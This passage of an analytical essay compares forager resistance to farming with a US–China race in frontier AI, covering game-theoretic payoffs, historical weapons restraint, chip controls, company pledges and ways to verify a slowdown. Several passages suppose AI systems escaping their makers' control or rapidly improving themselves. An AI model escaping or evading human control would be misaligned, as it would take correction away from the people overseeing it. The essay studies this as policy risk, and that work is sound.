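The claim that the world would eventually adopt farming has much better support. The astrophysicist Tom Murphy, in *Babylonian Banter*, thinks nobody could have stopped farming from emerging somewhere, and that competition then spread it. As an invented example, suppose 12 regions were suitable for farming, and each had an independent 50% chance of starting it in 10,000 years of stable climate. The chance that none would start is one in 4,096. If each region's chance were only 20%, farming would still begin somewhere 93% of the time. Regions can therefore differ widely, and any one of them may never start farming, even though farming is almost certain to begin somewhere.

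The regions were not fully independent, since they shared a climate that could have turned bad for all of them at once. Murphy also distrusts arguments about what might have happened, because the universe has run only once. That objection applies equally to the claim that nobody could have stopped farming, which is also about a history that did not happen. Farming's separate origins support that claim better than the outcome alone does, and they make worldwide adoption very likely but not certain.

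The idea that competition forces societies to take up farming is partly true. Foragers usually lost their land where growing numbers of farmers wanted it, but where farmers had no use for the land or were too few to take it, some foragers refused farming for longer than any modern state has existed.

### Whether "eventually" is enough

A determinist can accept every one of these delays and reply that farming won eventually. Richerson and colleagues say it does so "in the long run", but they set no date. They list seven things that could slow a region down, including geography, disease, a shortage of suitable plants, slow-changing social rules and ideology. Each is reasonable, but together they could explain almost any date of adoption, or why a region still had no farming in 1500 CE. The dates when regions took up farming are therefore a poor test of the theory that farming was inevitable.

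The theory does rule some things out. A durable farming society in the Ice Age would refute the claim that farming was impossible then, and foragers regularly taking good land from growing farming populations would refute the ratchet. Archaeologists have found neither. So the claim that farming was "eventually" inevitable is defensible as a modest determinism about the direction in which most of the world moved while the climate was stable, but not as a theory of what any particular people had to do, or when.

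The answer also depends on where one chooses to end the long run. Richerson and colleagues expect climate swings on an Ice Age scale to return at some point, which would make farming much harder to sustain. Murphy points out that humans have farmed for less than 5 percent of the time since *Homo sapiens* appeared, and thinks farming has not lasted long enough to show that it can go on indefinitely. If it cannot, someone in the far future might see farming as a temporary episode.

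A thousand years is short on that scale but long for the people living through it. Denmark's delay lasted about sixty generations. That delay mattered to the foragers of the time even though farming would eventually arrive, just as it matters whether a person dies at twenty or at eighty even though everyone dies.

Delay can also change who is there when a technology arrives and on what terms they adopt it. In the Rhine–Meuse delta, foragers took up farming piece by piece on their own land, and their descendants remained a large part of the population. Farmers reached Denmark after about as long a delay, but the foragers there left hardly any descendants among the farmers.

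## Does an AI race work like the spread of farming?

Denmark's foragers could go without farming for so long because farmers stayed off their land. People who make the race argument think countries can't delay AI in the same way. They say that if one country holds back, a rival will build the most powerful systems anyway and use them to dominate everyone else.

### Who makes the race argument

In the United States, the rival in the AI race is nearly always China. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement with the message "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces how technology firms and officials spread the idea of a race. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, used it to defend repealing President Biden's executive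 order on AI, which he said had held American companies back without regard to whether China would do the same. The administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the country was in a race for global dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes two later examples. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, called for steps to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals, and in September Trump proclaimed, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

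These people disagree about what winning would mean. Officials under Biden worried that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a lead nobody could reverse, so they restricted China's access to advanced chips. Sacks measures victory by how much of the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad. An analyst of Chinese technology, writing for the Lowy Institute, doubts the idea of an irreversible lead and traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

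The race argument is strongest against a country that stops alone. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, answered that an American ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China", where the head of Alibaba had just announced a plan for superintelligence with more than 53 billion dollars of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning behind such replies. Each state is supposed to do better by racing, whatever the other does, even if both know that the race could end in catastrophe.

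### What the critics dispute

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the race argument's assumptions that superintelligence would let the first state to have it overpower every other military, including nuclear forces, and that governments know this. If so, a nuclear-armed rival that saw itself losing would have good reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the leader finished the work. The leader could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if it could keep a vast project secret, or if its rivals thought they could still win, in which case the leader could not be sure of winning either.

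Katzke and Futerman see two further dangers. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even if they kept control, the few people running the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, so a country that raced to protect its democracy might lose it as a result of winning.

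This is a good reason for every government to prefer that nobody races, but it does not show that a government should hold back when it expects others to go ahead. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. A government sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it stops. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build. They reply that both governments would still prefer an agreement that neither will build.

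Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of two powers racing for a decisive advantage is untrue but could become true, because each side will speed up if it believes the other is racing. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), he and Cave had already looked for ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation. According to Transformer, China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and focuses on using AI across industry. The Chinese government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a huge programme to build general intelligence, and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch for government funding.

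The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent support. Government plans are also weak evidence about companies, and the heads of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu have all said they want to build general intelligence. Rendall and colleagues write more cautiously that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made an early case that restraint is common. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, geoengineering and many medicines. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Barnett and colleagues would answer that none of these technologies offers a quick and overwhelming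 advantage over rivals. Grace replies that a machine likely to kill its makers offers no advantage either, and a treaty is unnecessary when hardly anybody wants the thing it would ban. This argument works only if the danger is clear to the people deciding, and the sharpest disagreement is about how great the danger is.

### A two-player example

Roussel and colleagues trace the mathematical study of AI races to *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, competitors neglect safety to get ahead, and the danger grows when they know more about one another's progress.

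A simpler example with invented numbers shows what the dispute depends on. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. A country that races alone gains g from leading, and the other loses d from trailing. If both race, neither leads. Each country that races also imposes an expected harm on both countries of c, the probability of a disaster multiplied by its severity. If neither races, both get 0.

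When the rival holds back, racing yields g − c, so holding back is better if c is larger than g. When the rival races, racing yields −2c and holding back yields −d − c, so holding back is better if c is larger than d. With g = 3, d = 6 and c = 4, a country's results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Race | −1 | −8 |

The best choice is to do whatever the rival does. If both hold back, neither gains by switching to racing. If both race, neither gains by stopping, although each is 8 worse off than if nobody had raced. Restraint is therefore stable only if each country is confident enough about the other. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, holding back is better when

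p > (d − c) / (d − g)

which here is two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is only 60 percent likely to hold back will race, even though it would much prefer that neither did. Inspections or a record of kept promises could raise its confidence above two-thirds without changing any of the payoffs.

If c is below 3, this kind of assurance no longer helps. With c = 2, racing alone yields 1, so a country will race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. Both countries then race and get −4 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Only a change in the payoffs would help, such as a penalty for racing alone that is larger than the 1 gained. If c is above 6, assurance is unnecessary. With c = 7, a country whose rival races gets −13 by holding back and −14 by racing too, so the fact that the other side will build it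 anyway is no reason to race.

Governments act on their own estimates of c, which may differ. If one estimates it at 7 and the other at 2, the first holds back while the second races. Governments may also ignore harm to other countries. A disaster caused by two countries could affect nearly two hundred, and a government that counts only the harm to itself will race at levels of danger that the rest of the world would not accept.

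Roussel and colleagues find the same patterns in a fuller model, which adds the gap between leader and follower and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They assume that a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of experts. Racing is most tempting when the two are almost level. When one is well ahead, the leader may prefer to pause while the follower takes risks to catch up. They think the conditions for a stable pause are limited now but improving, because more people see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence for this change is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which don't reliably predict what governments will do.

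The size of the payoffs matters as much as their order. Katzke and Futerman give a payoff table, but two of its entries seem to be the wrong way round, because as printed a state does best to hold back even against a rival that races. With those entries swapped, the table fits the game they describe, and a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. That is why they believe inspection need not be perfect. The threshold in the example above was two-thirds, but nobody has measured the real payoffs.

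The payoffs also depend on one another, which is the most useful lesson of *The Manhattan Trap*. AI would give a decisive lead only if it improved extremely fast, which would also leave people the least time to keep it under control. Anyone who argues that g and d are huge should therefore expect c to be large too, unless they have a separate reason to think such a system will be easy to control.

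Grace points out that safety research can also help a rival, which the two-player example leaves out. In one of Grace's models, the rival spends nothing on safety, and a country that spends everything on it gives up its whole 50 percent chance of arriving first, but half of its safety work still benefits the rival. The country does best to spend everything on safety, even though AI in this model has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom if nobody makes it safe. Grace notes that other numbers would give a different answer, but the model shows that a country facing a racer has options besides racing or doing nothing.

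### Competition and the speed of adoption

Dafoe's mechanism works only if competition between states makes them adopt technology. The best statistical evidence comes from *Technological Change and the International System*, by the political scientist Helen Milner and the data journalist Sondre Solstad. The paper tracks how fast nearly 160 countries took up twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. It compares this with how concentrated power was among states, measured by population, armed forces, military spending, steel production and energy use. Milner and Solstad expected states to feel more threatened when power was less concentrated, and wars and military disputes were more common at such times.

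Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. In an average year, their use of a technology per person grew by 4.26 percent. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated, it grew by 5.6 percent, which is about 31 percent faster. Changes in the balance of power came before changes in adoption, not after them. The relationship was about 20 percent stronger when the analysis left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against a foreign threat.

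Sweden's railways show how this could happen. Members of parliament had rejected state funding for more than 25 years, partly because large landowners feared the political effects of industry. Then the Crimean War broke out in 1853, more than a thousand miles away. Supporters began comparing railways to fortifications, and parliament soon agreed to pay. By the early 1870s the state was spending almost 15 percent of its revenue on them.

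This supports Dafoe, but it is weaker evidence for the race argument. Competition changed how fast countries adopted technology, but they also adopted it quickly in calmer times. Milner and Solstad did not test whether states that adopted slowly lost territory or independence. Railways and tractors also had no large c, since one country's railways did not put its neighbours at risk of catastrophe. The study covers the adoption of existing technology, whereas the AI race is largely about inventing something new. Milner and Solstad found no link between the balance of power and the pace of invention for these twenty technologies.

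### Farming and AI compared

Several writers have compared recent technology with farming. O'Lemmon (2022), in *The worst mistake 2.0?*, argues that the digital revolution, like farming, has brought inequality, worse health and concentrated power, and that societies are unlikely to reverse either. The environmental campaigner Tony Lowes, in the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* (2026), warns that farming's benefits were uneven and wants people to decide how to share the gains from AI before they depend on it. Both discuss what a technology does to those who adopt it, but say little about whether rivals force anyone to adopt it.

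Others are wary of the comparison. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses historical parallels only to suggest patterns and does not expect AI to repeat any of them. Jedlička prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people can choose whether to go through. Denmark's foragers chose not to take up farming, but farmers eventually arrived anyway. Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing depends on AI shifting the balance of power suddenly, as nuclear weapons do. If AI spreads gradually through economies, other states can keep up. A slow spread like farming's would remove the need to be first, though a country might still have to adopt the technology eventually.

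An AI race and the spread of farming differ most plainly in speed. Farmers in Denmark probably took centuries to outnumber the foragers. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, although sceptics reply that new ideas must still pass through procurement and production. If the forecast is even roughly right, a country that held back would have years to change its mind, whereas foragers had centuries. Faster progress would make falling behind more harmful, but it would also leave less time to find faults in the technology.

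The harm also falls on different people. Early farmers suffered most of the harm from farming themselves, in longer hours and poorer growth. They could take their neighbours' land, which is part of d, but a failed harvest in one village did not endanger foragers along the coast. So c was close to zero, and by the logic of the example nearly everyone should have hurried to farm. Many foragers did not because g was also small, if Bowles is right about how much food an hour of farming produced, and d was small wherever farmers did not want the land. The trouble of changing how one lives, which the example leaves out, was then enough to keep them foraging.

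Few people doubt that leading in AI would be valuable. The case for restraint rests mainly on c being large, and refusals of farming do not show whether societies will give up something they want because it endangers everybody. The closest match to that kind of restraint is the Moriori law against killing. Each group on the Chatham Islands could hold back because it was confident that the others would, and a ceremony in which boys put down their fathers' weapons maintained that confidence. The law failed when people arrived who had never accepted it.

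Distance gave foragers some protection, and land that farmers could not use gave them more. Neither would protect a country from an AI system that escaped its makers' control, even if that country had never built one, since software can cross an ocean in seconds. Nuclear weapons may provide some protection against a rival's AI, because a state that can retaliate is hard to conquer even if its technology is behind. Rendall and colleagues report disagreement about whether superintelligence could overcome this deterrent by finding submarines and mobile missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would probably defeat such an effort.

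Thousands of communities decided whether to farm, and people began farming independently about ten times, so no agreement could have prevented farming. Only a few companies, nearly all in two countries, can now build the most capable AI. If both governments held back and restrained their companies, no third country could quickly take their place. Milner and Solstad note that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons, and that this was easier because power was concentrated. Having few participants makes an agreement easier to reach, but each one that breaks it does more damage. The number of participants may also grow as the technology becomes cheaper to copy.

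O'Lemmon points out that the first people to plant seeds could not have foreseen the harm that farming would do, whereas people can watch the effects of digital technology as they happen. But most of the foragers in the nine cases could learn about farming from neighbours or ancestors who had done it. Unlike the first farmers, people today have forecasts and early warnings, but they cannot yet observe a society that lives with superintelligence.

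Farming became hard to give up once the population had outgrown what wild food could support. Countries could similarly come to depend on AI as firms stop training people to do the work, although they could probably rebuild those skills faster than a crowded valley could return to foraging. Losing control of a system more capable than its makers might be irreversible. Restraint is easier to undo, because a country that holds back can start later, as Denmark's foragers could have done in any spring for more than a thousand years. Waiting did them little harm until farmers wanted their land, and the race argument depends on the claim that waiting would do far more harm now.

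## Which conditions for restraint exist for frontier AI?

Foragers who went without farming for a long time had good wild food, neighbours who did not want their land or could not take it, and centuries to change their minds. A country that wanted to hold back from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, would need equivalents of all three. It would also need an agreement that its rivals would keep and that it could check, which no foraging people is known to have had.

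### Weapons that states gave up

States have declined powerful technologies within living memory. Maas, who collected the 160 or so candidate cases, describes many of them in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how common this is because unbuilt weapons get little attention and later observers assume they would never have worked.

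Some cases on the list are weak evidence of restraint. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas blames the decline of early electric cars on a taste for petrol cars, which buyers considered more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. By Maas's own account, only a few of the decisions were due to worry about risk, treaties or public opinion.

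Maas also names features that helped a country stop on its own: a long development path with nothing to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. AI lacks the first two, since each company sells one model while building the next, and several companies compete. Public aversion has grown since Maas wrote. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September 2026 data centres were unpopular and members of Congress thought cracking down on AI would win votes.

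The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for rivals jointly giving up a whole class of technology. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty took effect in 1975 with no provision for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the treaty, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

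The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention on a large scale, and the United States suspected this but did not restart its own programme. Its nuclear weapons already deterred an attack, and germs are hard to control on a battlefield, so in terms of the payoff example it lost little by trailing. Governments that expect a lead in AI to be decisive would be less willing to tolerate cheating, and would need inspections that the convention never had.

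### What a country would go without

If a country stopped building more capable models, the models it already had would be the nearest equivalent to the foragers' wild food. Its people could go on using those models for programming, research and office work. Its companies could also keep building narrower systems that do not make plans or act on their own, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins.

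This alternative is better than the one most groups that refused a technology had, but it has two weaknesses. A narrow system can still be dangerous if it is good at designing viruses or breaking into computers. And, as in Denmark, an alternative that keeps people comfortable does not necessarily protect them from competitors.

The other objection is that holding back would cost lives, because future models might cure diseases that existing ones cannot. Maas notes that longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, have mostly wanted advanced AI to arrive eventually, partly for the scientific progress and partly for help against other catastrophes. An example with invented benefits shows how large the cost of delay might be. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay costs 6 million lives. If the same technology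 might also kill all 8 billion people alive, a year's delay saves more lives than it costs when it lowers that risk by more than

6 million / 8,000 million = 0.075 percent

or 0.075 percentage points. If AI could prevent every death, the figure would be 0.75 points. The calculation leaves out the illness and poverty that AI might relieve, and it also leaves out everyone who would never be born after a catastrophe.

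These thresholds are low, so people who see a serious risk of catastrophe should accept a delay that makes AI even slightly safer. It is harder to tell whether a delay would have that effect. Researchers might use the year to learn how to control more capable systems, but a less careful developer might use it to take the lead, which could raise the risk.

### Chips as a barrier

Compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, is the closest equivalent to the sea or marsh that protected some foragers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced AI chips and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A country cut off from these suppliers would need many years to replace them.

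*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, measures part of the resulting gap. It estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American firm Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. Comparing two sites does not measure the whole gap between the countries, and developers can spread their work over several data centres. Still, the estimate suggests that China could not quickly get far ahead of the United States if American companies paused.

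China could catch up much sooner than it could pull ahead, because following costs less than leading. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the strongest American models by months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, led them on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Any country that stopped building its own models could therefore still use these, but so could criminals.

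Moonshot is a small example of a Chinese developer accepting a weaker model for the sake of safety. The Next Web reported in October that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the gain.

American export controls on chips keep the barrier in place. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened them just before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new controls among the strains on relations between the two countries. The controls lengthen the American lead, which gives American companies more room to slow down, but they also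 make it harder for the two countries to agree to slow down together.

In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The controls would apply to companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or app, or to technology that is already public. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese policy, reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The rules would restrict who may receive Chinese technology, but Chinese companies could still develop it freely.

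### How much time there is

Evidence from inside one leading company suggests that AI developers have much less time to reconsider than foragers had, and that this time is shrinking. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

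The estimate covers one company and tasks with clear goals, and progress on vaguer work may be slower. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. The precaution is reasonable, but it prevents other outsiders from checking the conclusion. Still, METR had more access than anyone else outside the company, and its finding is the best public evidence on the question.

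Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay that developers should slow down. According to Berkowitz, Amodei thinks the main limit is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slowed down more, he thinks, Chinese projects would pull ahead and endanger national security.

Suppose an American company leads a Chinese one by six months and both advance at the same speed. If the American company pauses for four months, it is still two months ahead. If it pauses for a year, it ends up six months behind. Now suppose AI doubles the pace of research at both companies. The Chinese company can then close the same gap in three months, so the longest pause that keeps the American company ahead is half as long. If AI speeds up only the American company, its lead grows, and it can pause for longer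 without losing it. The secrecy that frustrates outside readers of METR's report may therefore help a company that wants to slow down later.

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser, draws the opposite conclusion from the same worry. He argues that any slowdown lets rivals without such scruples catch up, and he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government if they meant what they said. This objection is strong against a long pause by one company or one country. It is weaker against a pause shorter than the developer's lead over its rivals, and it does not apply to a pause that rivals join. A less careful developer could also be American. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, so Meta might gain if the other laboratories slowed down without it.

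The claim that China has no such scruples has also become less certain. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having similar doubts. In November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay whose author warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay places no limits on AI development, and the party may have published it to influence foreigners. But party officials pay attention to what *Qiushi* prints, so the essay is some evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously enough to discuss it.

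### Promises, bills and talks

The companies' own promises came first. On 12 September 2026, within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, but they did not agree on a pace. Altman said that slowing down did not mean stopping, and that progress would remain rapid. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News, experts suspected that the two companies wanted to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight.

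Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of controls and auditing and a vague reference to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

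The companies have since agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could meet every deadline and still build more capable models as fast as it can.

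Earlier arrangements are just as light. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements* (2026). In June Trump signed an executive order asking companies for early access to their models. The final order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, when the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from advocacy groups, asked Trump to publish it.

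Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but that it has little chance of passing in a Republican-controlled Congress.

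The bill's definition is a problem because it covers systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach human-level performance, and frontier models already match skilled people at a wide range of tasks. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would make existing AI illegal. If so, people would lose the models they already have, and being able to keep using those is what makes holding back bearable. That month Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The bill would also bind only developers under American law, although its sponsors want the United States to seek matching agreements abroad.

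The US and China have started to talk. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen summit in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government has explained how that would work. Xi also urged the two countries to coordinate on safety there, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Both countries had endorsed a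 declaration on trustworthy AI in New Delhi in February, along with 84 others, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Restrains development? |
|---|---|---|
| Company heads' support for a slower pace | No | It would, but they have agreed no pace |
| White House accord | No | No, it calls for monitoring and audits |
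| Early government access to models | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not unless Congress passes it | It would |
| American chip export controls | Yes | They slow Chinese developers only |
| China's AI export controls | Advance registration is; the rest is a draft | No, they limit what leaves China |
| *Qiushi* essay | No | No |
| US–China talks and understandings | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration | No | No |

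The only binding measure that slows anyone's AI development is one that a country has imposed on its rival, which is close to the opposite of restraint.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) explains how Amodei ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on models that can build improved versions of themselves. Amodei compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice little advantage and could greatly improve safety.

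Nobody can count progress in AI from outside the way Cold War inspectors could count missile silos. Large data centres are hard to hide because they draw enormous amounts of electricity, and Epoch AI has estimated the capacity of a Chinese site it does not run. But outside observers cannot see what a data centre's chips are computing.

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how developers train their models. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat parts of the training to check that the record produced the same fingerprints. They could do this in a data centre that both sides trusted, so that the inspectors would not learn the developer's secrets.

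Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a forbidden training run used a fraction f of a country's chips, the chance that n randomly chosen chips would all miss it is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a run used 1 percent of a country's chips, 300 checks would miss it about 5 percent of the time, whether the country had one million chips or ten million. Detecting a run on 0.1 percent with the same confidence would take about 3,000 checks. This works only for chips the inspectors know about. They could track TSMC's chips as they left the factory, but China would also have to open its own chip factories to inspection. The Soviet Union hid a large weapons programme behind civilian work, and a government could similarly try to hide a stock of unregistered chips.

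Shavit's scheme would also miss some of the most important developments. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute, so any fixed limit on training would gradually become easier to evade. A speed limit on self-improvement would be even harder to check, because a company could speed up its research by running thousands of copies of an existing model, without any large training run. Inspectors would have to track the progress of the research itself.

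A few outside evaluators can now examine work inside frontier AI companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. These arrangements are voluntary and do not restrain development, but METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is the kind of measurement a speed limit on AI development would require.

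The Chinese government is unlikely to rely on inspections by American organisations that American companies chose to admit, and the United States would be just as doubtful of Chinese ones. Each would probably want its own inspectors, or some from a third country, inside the other's most valuable companies. Neither government has publicly offered to allow this.

Relying on people who work on the technology to report violations may be a cheaper check. The West learned how large the Soviet germ weapons programme was mainly from scientists who left, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, about 14 years after the treaty took effect. AI companies employ thousands of people who would know about a secret training run, and some of them have already publicly supported a ban on superintelligence. An agreement that protected employees who reported violations would make cheating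 riskier in both countries, though an employee in China would take a far greater personal risk.
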